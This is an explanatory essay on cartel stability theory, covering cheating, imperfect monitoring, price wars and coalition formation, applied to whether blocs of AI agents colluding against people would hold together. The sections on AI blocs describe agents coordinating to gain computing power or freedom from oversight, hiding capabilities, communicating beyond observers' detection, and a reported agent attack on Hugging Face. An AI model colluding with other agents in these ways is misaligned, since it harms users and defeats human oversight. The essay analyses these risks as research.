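# Cartel stability theory and whether blocs of AI agents would hold together

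## What holds a cartel together, and what a bloc of AI agents would be

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to restrict competition among themselves and share the gain. The members are usually firms that sell the same product, and they usually agree to produce less and charge more. *Cartels* (2018), an entry by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, lists other forms of agreement: dividing a market by territory, allotting customers to particular sellers, rigging bids at auctions and fixing terms of sale other than price. Governments have often helped set up cartels, but since the Second World War most governments have come to ban them.

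The members of a cartel remain rivals. Each keeps its own accounts, and each would earn more if the others kept to the agreement while it did not. Since George Stigler published "A Theory of Oligopoly" in 1964, economists have argued about why some cartels last and others collapse. Their argument now bears on whether several capable AI systems would stay united if they found that they could gain by acting together against human interests.

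### Why restriction pays, and why each member wants to sell more

A simple example has four sellers of an identical product, each with a cost of 4 per unit. Customers buy 20 units at a price of 4, and one unit fewer for every 1 that the price rises. If the sellers compete on price, the price falls to 4 and nobody earns anything above cost. If they together offer only 10 units, the price settles at 14 and each unit earns 10 above cost. That gives each seller 25 and the group 100, which is the most a monopolist could earn.

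If one member sells 3.5 units instead of the agreed 2.5, total supply rises to 11 and the price falls to 13. That member's earnings rise from 25 to 31.5. The other three lose 7.5 between them, most of which goes to the cheat, so the group as a whole loses only 1. Every member can make this calculation, but if all four add a unit, the price drops to 10 and each earns 21, less than the original 25. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) calls this a Prisoners' Dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, but all do worse if all break it. The American Economic Association gives the example of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), in which a country makes more money by pumping more oil when every other member is cutting production to prop up the price.

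A seller can gain much more by cutting its price than by quietly selling an extra unit, because buyers of an identical product go to whoever is cheapest. If the others hold at 14, a member that charges 13.99 gets all the customers, provided it can produce enough to serve them, and collects nearly the whole 100 until the others cut their prices too. The price then falls to cost.

If four equal sellers share a monopoly profit of 100 per period, each earns 25. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly 100 until they respond, after which all four earn nothing.

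Economists call the undercutting a deviation, or cheating, because a member breaches the agreed conduct for its own gain. The punishment is what the other members do afterwards to make the deviation unprofitable. The detection lag is the number of periods for which the deviation pays before they respond.

The zero at the end of the example is the Nash benchmark, the outcome when each party does the best it can for itself in a single period, given what the others do. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that when sellers with identical products and equal costs compete on price, the benchmark price equals cost. If the same four sellers instead chose quantities and let the market set the price, each would sell 4 units at a price of 8 and earn 16. A cheat would then lose 9 per period from a return to the benchmark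 instead of 25, so the threat would be much weaker. Members can sometimes punish a cheat more severely than by returning to the benchmark. Ivaldi and colleagues mention temporary price wars that push profits below the normal level, and a European court case in which shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company's vessels.

Undercutting brings in about 75 extra at once and costs 25 in every later period. Whether it is profitable overall depends on the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a member gives to a gain one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, next period's 25 counts as 22.5 today and the 25 after that as 20.25. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at an interest rate R, the factor is 1/(1+R). A chance that the arrangement will end lowers it further. With 5 per cent interest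 and a 10 per cent chance in each period that the arrangement ends for some outside reason, the factor is 0.9 divided by 1.05, or about 0.86.

The length of a period also matters. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization*, tie the discount factor to the real time between decisions and infer that colluding firms should want to shorten that time, for instance by giving up long-term contracts. By Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, four equal sellers who respond after one period need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to make keeping to the agreement worthwhile.

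### The three tasks of a cartel

A cartel needs more than patient members. Levenstein and Suslow group the problems it must solve into three tasks: agreeing on what each member will do, preventing cheating, and keeping outsiders from undoing the restriction.

Real cartel members find it harder to agree than the four sellers, for whom 25 each is the obvious split. They differ in size, costs and ambition, and many divisions of the profit would leave all of them better off than a price war. Theory can identify which outcomes would be stable but, as Ivaldi and colleagues concede, it does not predict which of them an industry will settle on, or whether it will settle on any. Firms that have fixed a price also start to compete on credit, delivery or quality, so negotiations that begin with prices and market shares tend to expand to terms of sale, advertising, transport costs and production capacity.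 When demand shifts or one member's costs fall, the members have to bargain again.

Following Stigler, the theoretical literature focuses mostly on cheating. A member that has just lost customers may not know whether a rival secretly cut its price or people are buying less. Economists call this problem imperfect monitoring, because members see only noisy signs of what the others did. Punishing on weak evidence starts needless price wars, but waiting for strong evidence lengthens the detection lag.

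The outsiders are the fringe (suppliers that do not belong to the cartel) and firms that might enter the market. A price of 14 on a product that costs 4 to make attracts both. Entry reduces the cartel's profit, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that it also weakens the punishment for cheating. Members are deterred from cheating by the loss of future cartel profits. If a newcomer is going to compete those profits away regardless, a member has little left to lose and may as well undercut today. Admitting the newcomer to the cartel increases the temptation to cheat, because with five equal members instead of four, each share falls from 25 to 20 and the immediate gain from undercutting grows from 75 to 80.

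Levenstein and Suslow observe in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* that cartels use communication for each of the three tasks. In their work on cartels that American and European authorities have convicted since 1990, they add that members still relied heavily on meeting face to face, despite rapid advances in communications. They suggest this is because members have two reasons to distrust each other, the incentive to cheat and the illegality of the cartel.

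### Collusion without an agreement

Rivals can also keep prices high without communicating, because each expects retaliation if it cuts. This is tacit collusion, in which expected retaliation holds prices or outputs away from the competitive level without an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues note that "tacit coordination" would be a better term from a lawyer's point of view, since the parties need not communicate. In the published version of their study, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) write that the legal treatment of collusion depends on whether it is explicit, tacit or a mixture.

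No court will enforce an illegal price-fixing agreement, so the members of a secret cartel depend on the fear of retaliation, just as rivals who collude without talking do. Meetings help the members choose one outcome among many and find out who has cheated. Because stability depends on retaliation in both cases, the theory is easier to apply to parties that sign nothing and may not communicate in any way people would recognise.

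### A bloc of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision. A bloc of AI agents is a group of them, possibly with different aims, that coordinate to gain at the expense of people or outsiders. The gain might be money, computing power, access to systems or freedom from oversight.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems can fail, uses the broader term "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. That includes cooperation between agents with identical objectives, which cartel theory does little to explain, because an agent that wants exactly what its partners want gains nothing by cheating them. People rarely share goals so completely. Two teammates both want to win the match, for example, but each would also like to score.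 Developers, however, can easily give two AI agents the same goal. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out copies of one system, and a system together with its improved successors, as a particularly important case.

However, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of how the law might tell one AI agent from another, points out that a copy of a model with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. Counting distinct aims is therefore more useful than counting running programs. For the purposes of cartel theory, a member of a bloc is independent when it has something to gain at the other members' expense. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 do not fit that description well, because one developer ran them all and many shared an objective, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,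 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

It may also be hard to tell whether a bloc has an agreement. Agents can exchange information in forms very different from human speech, so *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) doubts that an observer could always detect collusion among them, let alone tell whether it was tacit or explicit. Agents can also act in step without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that correlated decisions may come from a common cause or process. Identical training would be one example, and human sellers have no close equivalent to it.

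A bloc of independent, rival AI agents working against people is still hypothetical. In early 2025, the same survey described the vast majority of work on AI collusion as either speculative or limited to learning agents in simple settings. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high are the closest deployed example, but the profit goes to the firms that use them.

The question, then, is conditional. Suppose that several capable agents could gain together at people's expense. Would any of the following break them up?

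- cheating, where a member stays in the bloc but takes more than its share
- defection, where a member leaves, perhaps to side with people
- rivalry over how to divide the gain
- outsiders, human or artificial, that supply what the bloc withholds or otherwise undo its advantage

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that two AIs have a rational motive to collude against people if doing so would advance their goals. Four sellers who all charge 14 have the same kind of motive to stick together, yet each would still rather undercut the others at 13.99. Whether the agents would ally in the first place is a separate dispute. In the discussion of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, one side hopes to play them off against each other, while a commenter expects some of them to form their own coalition.

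### Who plays which part

Several outside parties can each weaken a commercial cartel in a different way. When the members are AI agents, people may fill all of these roles.

| Role | In a commercial cartel | Facing a bloc of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buyers who pay the high price, and who can tempt a member with a large order | People who depend on the agents' work |
| Competitor | The fringe and new entrants | People who can do the work themselves, or with tools outside the bloc |
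| State | Legislators, prosecutors and courts | Governments of people |
| Operator of a member | Owners and managers, who keep the profit | Developers and users, who may be among the victims |

A cartel can buy off one party at the expense of the rest. According to *Cartels*, large customers sometimes get better prices than their smaller competitors and then help keep the cartel stable. States have also protected cartels with tariffs and regulations that shut outsiders out. People would have less reason to accept such a deal from a bloc of agents that threatened all of them. But in commerce people's interests differ, and a firm whose pricing agent colludes with a rival's agent gains at its customers' expense.

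The last row of the table shows where a bloc of AI agents would differ most from a commercial cartel. Economists call the party an agent acts for its principal. The usual problem between them is moral hazard, where the agent works less hard on the principal's project than it would on its own. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) applies this idea to software, and cites AI agents that pursued some other goal at their user's expense or hid what they could do. The owners of a price-fixing firm share in the proceeds, but the principals of a bloc's members could be the people it exploits, and they may be able to retrain an agent, restrict it or switch it off. A partial parallel is the case Levenstein and Suslow describe, in which a new owner takes over a member firm, discovers the illegal activity, pulls the firm out and applies for amnesty. People who run AI agents could be in that owner's position all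 the time, provided that they find out about the bloc and still have control of their agents.

That proviso is very important. A cartel that wins over the government must still contend with its customers and the fringe. People who had handed most of their work to agents and then lost control of them might also have lost much of their ability to compete with the agents or police them. A quarrel inside the bloc would not automatically help people either. When the four sellers fall out, the price drops from 14 to 4 and the customers keep the difference. Agents that fell out over computing power or access could fight over it, and no market mechanism would pass the gains to people.

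## Theory: secret cheating, late detection and noisy information

Rivals are likely to respond immediately to an open price cut, so a cartel member that wants to cheat has good reason to do it secretly. Stigler (1964) assumed that rivals would like to maximise their joint profit, and asked why only some groups manage it. He argued that the reason is the difficulty of policing the agreement, which he treated as a problem of information.

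When a seller and an industrial buyer agree a price in private, rivals have to judge from the customers they lose whether somebody is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player who should expect to lose 15 of 50 rounds loses 20. This could easily be bad luck, since a fair die would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. At the same rate of loss, 40 losses in 100 rounds would happen by chance about one time in fifty, and 400 in 1,000 practically never. A cheat can therefore keep profiting until there have been too many losses for bad luck to be a plausible explanation.

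Cheating is harder to detect when there are more rivals. If a cheating firm takes six customers evenly from three rivals, each rival loses two, but if it takes six from thirty rivals, most lose none. Stigler wanted his theory to explain, among other things, why large groups of firms cannot collude.

### How patient the members must be

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, assumed that everyone sees a deviation at once. Each member keeps to the agreement as long as all the others have. After any deviation, they all return permanently to the Nash benchmark. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The threat is credible because once the others are competing, a member does best by competing too.

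Let C be a member's profit per period while the agreement holds, D its profit in a period when it deviates, N its profit at the Nash benchmark, and δ the discount factor. A member that keeps to the agreement gets C now, δC next period, δ²C after that and so on, which adds up to C/(1−δ). A member that deviates gets D once and N in every later period, which adds up to D + δN/(1−δ). Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when

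δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator, D − C, is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator, D − N, is that gain plus the cheat's loss in each later period, C − N. The cartel therefore needs less patience when the gain from cheating is small or the punishment is heavy.

For the four sellers who compete on price, C is 25, D is nearly 100 and N is zero, so the threshold is the 0.75 mentioned earlier. With n equal sellers, it is 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for five sellers and 0.9 for ten.

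If the four sellers choose quantities instead, N rises to 16, so the punishment is milder, but the temptation to cheat is also much smaller. When the other three sell 7.5 units in total, a cheating seller does best by selling 6.25 units, which earns about 39. The threshold is then (39 − 25)/(39 − 16), or about 0.61, so milder punishment does not necessarily make a cartel less stable.

Now suppose that the others respond only after a detection lag of L periods. The cheat earns D for L periods and N afterwards. Everything after the lag carries the weight δ^L, and the same algebra gives

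δ^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

| Detection lag, in periods | Discount factor needed by four sellers competing on price | Discount factor needed by four sellers choosing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.976 | 0.96 |

The discount factor of about 0.86 from the earlier example is high enough to sustain collusion among price-setters with a one-period detection lag, but slightly too low with a two-period lag.

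The thresholds are less demanding than they look once periods are converted into calendar time. At 10 per cent interest a year, and with no risk that the cartel ends for outside reasons, the yearly discount factor is 1/1.1, or 0.909. A cartel of four price-setting sellers could then just tolerate a detection lag of three years. Most firms would notice within three years that they had lost all their customers. On this account, late detection breaks a cartel mainly when its members already doubt that it will last.

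### Price wars in which nobody cheated

In Friedman's model, the threat of punishment deters cheating, so nobody has to carry it out. Real cartels do have price wars, which economists used to interpret as either a fight against an entrant or the collapse of an agreement. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars could instead be part of how a working cartel holds together.

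In their model each firm chooses how much to produce, and no firm sees what the others produce. They all see the market price, which depends on total output and on a random demand shock that nobody observes. When the price is low, either a member has overproduced or customers have bought less. The members agree in advance on a trigger price and then follow a fixed routine:

1. Each member starts by producing its restricted share.
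2. If the price falls below the trigger, every member switches to its Nash benchmark output for a set number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
3. They then go back to restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger.

A member that produces an extra unit earns more today but also pushes the price down a little, which raises the chance of a price war. The members set the trigger price and the length of the wars so that each member's gain from slightly more output exactly equals its expected loss from the added risk. No member then has a reason to cheat, and none does. Wars still break out because demand sometimes falls far enough by itself to push the price below the trigger.

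Every member can work this out, so they all know that the low price came from weak demand. They fight anyway because, according to Green and Porter, each firm is already doing the best it can during a war, given that the others are competing. And if the members forgave low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, so they would all start doing it.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, using figures close to those Porter had estimated for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In each normal week, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger and starting a ten-week price war. On average, the industry has 40 normal weeks between price wars.

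The same figures can be applied to the four sellers who choose quantities. Each earns 25 in a normal week and 16 in a week of war, and since war takes up a fifth of the time, the average is 23.2. Ignoring interest, a ten-week war costs a seller about 72 compared with its average earnings. The most profitable deviation earns an extra 14 in one week. It is unprofitable only if it raises the chance of a war by about 20 percentage points, from 2.5 per cent to roughly 22. If the price is too noisy for one seller's output to affect the chance of a war that much, the members need longer wars or a higher trigger price, and both cost them money. They can also restrict output less than a monopolist would, which reduces the temptation to deviate and lets them have wars less often.

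Green and Porter concede that few industries fit their model exactly. The industry must be stable, and firms must be able to vary only their output, so that they cannot single out a suspected cheater for punishment. All firms must see the same price, and that price must be an unreliable guide to how much each firm produced. Publicly announced contracts or accurate, current market-share figures would remove the uncertainty that makes price wars necessary.

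In 1986, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti asked what the best punishment would be in this setting if it had to fall on all members alike. Sannikov and Skrzypacz summarise the answer in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. During a price war, members produce far more than the benchmark output, rather than returning to it for a fixed term. They do so willingly because a very low price makes an early return to collusion more likely. A member that held back its output would keep the price up and risk prolonging the war. In every period, the latest price alone determines whether members stay in their current regime or switch to the other one. Because these wars hurt more, members can reserve them for stronger evidence of cheating and so start fewer by mistake.

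### Temptation in booms

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner pointed out in 1986 that the temptation to cheat varies with demand even when everyone can see everything. A temporary boom increases the immediate profit from cheating but not the loss from punishment, which comes later, when demand has returned to normal.

Suppose the four price-setting sellers have a discount factor of 0.8. In an ordinary period, undercutting gains a seller 75 but loses it 25 in every later period. Those losses are worth 100 today, so the seller keeps to the agreement. Now suppose that in a rare boom the group could earn 200 in one period. Undercutting would gain a seller 150 and still cost it only 100. The cartel cannot sustain the monopoly price in that period, but it can survive by lowering the price until the group earns about 133. Undercutting then gains a seller 100 and is no longer profitable.

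Here the members see unusually strong demand and cut their prices in advance to reduce the temptation to cheat, whereas a Green-Porter price war follows unusually weak demand that the members cannot see. The argument depends on the boom being temporary. If the members expect demand to stay high, a cheat also stands to lose more in later periods, so the extra temptation largely disappears. According to *Cartels*, predictable fluctuations in demand do not generally undermine effective cartels, although rapid growth and unexpected shocks do. This suggests that members can usually adjust to a boom they expect.

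### Secret prices and public sales

In Green and Porter's model, output is secret and the price is public. In many real cartels, by contrast, members negotiate prices privately with buyers but tell one another how much they have sold, and some have hired auditors to check the figures. Stigler had a similar arrangement in mind. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, found that a price war does not deter cheating in this setting.

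Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either of them gets more than 70 per cent of the market. A firm that secretly cuts its price raises the chance that its own share exceeds 70 per cent and lowers the chance that its rival's does. For a small price cut these two effects cancel exactly, so the cut does not make a war more likely. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that, in a broad class of markets, no punishment that falls equally on all members can hold prices above the competitive level, however patient the members are. The proof assumes that total demand is fixed and that sales do not shift between firms when all firms change their prices by the same small amount. If total demand responds slightly to price, the members can collude slightly.

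Treating apparent cheats differently from apparent victims does work. Firms that have sold more than their quota compensate firms that have sold less. In the four-seller example, a member that undercuts the others sells all 10 units, 7.5 more than its quota, and earns 100. If it must pay 10 for each excess unit, it pays 75 and keeps 25, the same as it would have earned by complying. The price stays high throughout, so the group loses nothing by enforcing the rule.

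A member that refused to pay would save 75 but, if the cartel then broke up, lose 25 in every later period. The gain and loss are the same as for undercutting, so the threshold is again 0.75. Compensation lets the cartel punish the right firm, but members must be just as patient as before. They must also report their sales truthfully, which Harrington and Skrzypacz assume and say needs further study. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce its agreement without observing any firm's prices, sales or costs.

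### How faster reactions can destroy collusion

When members can see each other's conduct perfectly, reacting faster always helps the cartel, because a cheat has less time to profit. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this is not generally true when members see only noisy signs of that conduct. They compared the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter time for which members must hold their actions fixed, and a shorter delay before members receive accumulated information. Under perfect monitoring, all three changes have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but if the rate is already low, acting more often or receiving information sooner makes cooperation harder.

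The result depends on the kind of news members receive. Suppose a complaint about discounting reaches the cartel on average once every two years if everyone complies, and once a year if somebody cheats. The chance of a complaint on any day is about 0.14 per cent if everyone complies and 0.27 per cent if somebody cheats. Cheating doubles the chance however short the period, so members can sustain some cooperation by punishing when a complaint arrives.

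Now suppose that members receive only good news, such as a large joint order, which comes once a year if everyone complies and once every two years if somebody cheats. On more than 99 days out of 100, no order arrives in either case. If members punished one another after every day without good news, they would be punishing nearly all the time. In this case, frequent action makes cooperation impossible, at least with punishments that fall on everyone alike.

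Sannikov and Skrzypacz took up the case in 2007 in which news never arrives in separate pieces at all. They studied two firms that choose quantities and watch a price that fluctuates constantly. Their result rests on three assumptions:

- information arrives in a continuous noisy stream, without sudden revealing events
- firms can change their output quickly in response to it
- the price depends only on total output, so it does not reveal which firm overproduced

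As the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn by colluding falls to what they would earn at the Nash benchmark.

If the firms already act often and the time between decisions falls to a hundredth of what it was, the gain from cheating for one period falls in about the same proportion. But a price averaged over a shorter period is noisier, so the firms have worse evidence each time they decide whether to start a price war. To keep deterring cheating, they must accept a chance of a false alarm in each period that falls only to about a tenth of what it was. Because there are now a hundred times as many periods, they fight roughly ten times as many needless price wars a year. If the periods keep getting shorter, the price wars eventually use up everything the firms gain from collusion.

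Fast firms can't behave like slow ones by ignoring daily prices and reviewing the average at the end of each month, because they see the prices in the meantime. After two weeks of high prices, a firm knows that the review will probably go well, so it can safely overproduce for the rest of the month. After two weeks of low prices, it would want to cut back to avoid a war, and it expects its rival to cut back too. Since the rival will bear part of the cost of avoiding a war, each firm overproduces from the start.

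Payments between the firms do not solve the problem either. If firm B has to pay firm A whenever the price is low, B has a reason to limit its output, but A has a reason to overproduce. Because the price reflects only the firms' total output, any payment based on it that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so.

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example, annual interest is 10 per cent and the daily price typically swings by about as much as the monopoly price. Full collusion would raise each firm's profit 12.5 per cent above the benchmark. If the firms change output 100 times a year, they can gain at most 1.5 per cent. They do best by changing output less often than that, but not so rarely that a cheat profits for a long time before anyone can respond.

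In a related simulation, firms cannot collude even though the price paths under collusion and competition are easy to tell apart at a glance. Knowing that an agreement is working overall does not help them detect a brief, small deviation by one member. Sannikov and Skrzypacz obtain the same result outside pricing, for partners whose private efforts add up to a joint outcome.

### How a cartel can get round the problem

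Each assumption points to something a cartel could change. If information reaches members late, they must judge a longer period of conduct at once, with better evidence and no chance to adjust along the way. A survey published regularly by an independent agency has a similar effect, since members can ignore daily prices and wait for the survey. Members can also exchange figures for each firm so they know whom to punish. The lysine cartel did both when it stopped policing a target price and began collecting each member's sales figures every month.

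However, choosing to be slow requires some trust. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider firms that pick their own reaction speed before they start to collude. If the firms can see each other's choices, they settle on a moderate speed. If the choices are secret, each firm makes itself as fast as possible so that it can react to prices as they come in, and collusion becomes impossible.

Capacity limits can also sustain a cartel. Suppose neither firm can produce more than the monopoly output. They can take turns, with one producing at full capacity while the other produces nothing and receives the profit as a payment. The active firm can't produce more because it is already at capacity, and the idle firm would only reduce its own payment by producing. This arrangement achieves full collusion even at high speed.

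The impossibility result has other limits. If the time between decisions stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can get close to full collusion, so very patient members can tolerate considerable noise. The proof also covers only strategies that depend on public information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz suspect that firms could do no better by also using their private memory of their past actions, but do not prove it.

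Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the theory in the laboratory in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Participants repeatedly chose outputs and saw only noisy prices, while the experimenters varied how long participants had to wait before changing output. Quick reactions no longer helped participants collude once prices were noisy. This result supports the central idea, but it is weaker than the complete collapse of collusion that Sannikov and Skrzypacz derive for the extreme case.

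A long detection lag threatens a group if its members doubt that they have much of a future together. Noise harms the group if they cannot trace a bad result to one member and punish that member. Speed harms it only if, in addition, information arrives gradually and the members cannot commit to waiting for more.

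## Theory: who joins, who stays outside and who enters

A firm can profit from its rivals' restraint without cheating. It can openly decline to join the cartel, charge the high price and sell as much as it likes. Models of secret cheating mostly take the list of members as given, so economists needed a separate theory of who joins.

Most of that theory uses two tests from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Each firm considers how the cartel would change its price in response to the firm's own move, but assumes that no other firm would then join or leave.

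### Why outsiders earn more than members

In their model, all firms have the same costs, and each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. The cartel sets the price. Firms outside the cartel, the fringe, take that price as given and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Members stop earlier to keep the price up. Members and outsiders sell at the same price, but members give up units they could have sold at a profit.

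A member still earns more as the cartel grows. The figures below use the demand and cost curves from d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, applied to an industry of ten firms. Each firm's profit under competition is set to 100.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

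Outsiders earn more than members whatever the cartel's size, yet a cartel of three is stable. A member earns 102.3 and would earn only 102.0 if it left, because the remaining two would charge less. An outsider earns 104.7 and would earn only 104.2 if it joined as a fourth member. But a cartel of three raises the price by only about 2 per cent, whereas all ten firms together would raise it by a third.

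D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with a single firm that sets the price and adds outsiders one at a time until the next one would lose by joining or none remain. Because the last firm to join gained by joining, no member gains by leaving. The proof fails if firms are so small that one departure has no effect on the price. A member that leaves then earns an outsider's higher profit at the same price, so no cartel is stable.

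Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found a similar pattern among language models that set prices. Of the three models that colluded, the one that led the price increases earned the least.

### A cartel that acts as one seller

Cartels fare worse when firms choose quantities. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and its price is 60 minus the total quantity sold. The cartel acts as one seller, and each outsider is a separate seller. With m independent sellers, each sells 60/(m+1) units at a price of 60/(m+1), so each earns (60/(m+1))². The cartel's members share one seller's profit.

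| Cartel members, out of four firms | Price | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | – | 144 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 112.5 | 225 | 144 |
| 3 | 20 | 133.3 | 400 | 225 |
| 4 | 30 | 225 | – | 400 |

No cartel in this table is internally stable. All four firms earn more in the full cartel (225 each) than with no cartel (144 each), but any one of them can get 400 by leaving while the other three stay together. If the industry has only two firms, the full cartel is stable because each firm gets 450 in it and would get 400 by leaving. With three firms it is already unstable, since each gets 300 in the cartel and would get 400 by leaving. Lecture slides by the economist Milliou give the general rule that, with identical products, a cartel is stable only if the industry consists of two firms and both belong.

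When three of four firms form a cartel, they earn less than they would without one. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) explained why in *Losses from Merger*. Before the cartel forms, each firm sells 12 units and the three earn a combined 432. If the outsider kept selling 12, the three could cut their output from 36 units to 24 and earn 576. But the outsider responds by expanding to 20 units, so the three together sell 20 units at a price of 20 and earn 400.

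In this kind of market, with straight-line demand and constant costs, Salant and colleagues found that combining always loses money unless at least 80 per cent of the firms take part. The published version, *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), treats such losses as a warning about models that assume which firms merge. All three cartel members here would be better off if their cartel dissolved, whereas economists usually expect a member's defection to hurt the others.

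A cartel in the price-leadership model avoids such losses because it knows how outsiders will respond and could always choose the competitive price. A cartel that chooses quantities takes the outsiders' output as given. Salant and colleagues acknowledge the objection that firms sophisticated enough to merge would hardly make such a naive assumption afterwards. Mergers can also save costs, but the savings may be too small to offset what the merged firms lose to outsiders.

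### Treaties that nobody can enforce

A country that reduces its pollution pays the cost itself, but every country shares the benefit. It can also stay out of a treaty or withdraw from one, since no court can force it to take part. In the early 1990s, economists began applying the cartel stability tests to environmental treaties.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable groups of cooperating countries exist but are small. Large ones appear when countries' environments depend little on one another. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

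The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of Barrett's with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each has a net benefit of 3,800. Signatories choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. If three sign, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. If all ten signed, each would get 20,000, so the three-country treaty achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

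The limit is three members because a country in a larger treaty saves more by leaving than it loses. A country that leaves a treaty of four saves 3,000 in costs and loses 2,400 in benefits, because it and the remaining three all reduce pollution by less. A country that leaves a treaty of ten saves 19,800 and loses 7,200. As the treaty grows, each member has to reduce pollution by more, and the saving from leaving grows faster than the loss.

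With other benefit and cost curves, a stable treaty can have any number of signatories from none to all. But when many countries are involved, the treaty attracts most of them only if full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. One country's departure hardly affects the others, so it is not in their interest to respond strongly. A weak response deters a country from leaving only if membership costs it little, which usually means that the treaty changes little.

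Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the main model formally and found that a stable agreement has two, three or four signatories whenever there are at least five countries. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

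The pessimistic results depend on several assumptions:

- each party decides alone whether to belong, and may join or leave at will
- those who remain keep cooperating, at whatever level now suits them best
- a party that leaves expects nobody to follow it
- members cannot pay one another or keep the benefits from outsiders
- parties keep to the agreement as long as they belong

Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this "small stable coalitions" view with a more optimistic one, in which all the countries concerned can form a stable group. Which view is right depends largely on what the other members do after one leaves. In the four-firm example, each firm earns 225 in the full cartel. A firm that leaves earns 400 if the other three stay together but only 144 if they all go their own way, so leaving makes sense only if the others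 stay together.

### What could hold a larger group together

Diamantoudi (2005), in *Stable cartels revisited*, objected that firms in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model foresee how the price will change when they leave the cartel, but not that other firms will then leave too. In the four-firm example, the three remaining firms earn 133 each, and any of them could get 225 by leaving. The last two would then separate, since each earns 112.5 if they stay together and 144 if they split. The first firm to leave would end up with 144, less than the 225 it earned in the full cartel.

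*Constructive Proof of Existence and Characterization of the Farsighted Stable Set* (Nakanishi and Kamijo, 2008) sets out the test that follows from this objection. A chain of firms leaving or joining the cartel counts as a threat only if every firm in the chain prefers the final outcome to its position just before it moves. A set of cartel sizes is stable if no such chain leads from one size in the set to another, and at least one leads into the set from every size outside it.

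For the four quantity-setting firms, both the full cartel and the absence of any cartel pass the test, so it does not explain how the firms would get from one to the other. With six firms, a cartel of five can hold together while one firm stays outside, although none of the possible cartels passes the original test.

In *International environmental agreements*, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015) found that treaties, too, can be much larger when countries foresee one another's reactions, even if groups of countries can leave together. An earlier study of foresight, *International Environmental Agreements*, notes that these larger treaties are not always efficient. Osmani (2011) looked for farsighted coalitions in a climate model with sixteen world regions and reported considerable gains for both welfare and the environment.

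This reply depends on the group unraveling quickly. If the other three firms stayed together for three periods before splitting up, the firm that left would earn 400 in each of those periods. At the earlier discount factor of 0.86, those earnings would more than make up for its lower profits afterwards.

A minimum-participation rule makes the collapse a term of the agreement. If the agreement takes effect only when all four firms sign, each firm chooses between a profit of 225 with the cartel and 144 without it, so it signs. The rule works only if the others would really abandon the agreement when one refuses. The quantity-setting firms would, because each member of a three-firm cartel earns less than it would with no cartel. In the price-leadership model, the remaining members always earn more together than under competition, so they would be tempted to go ahead anyway.

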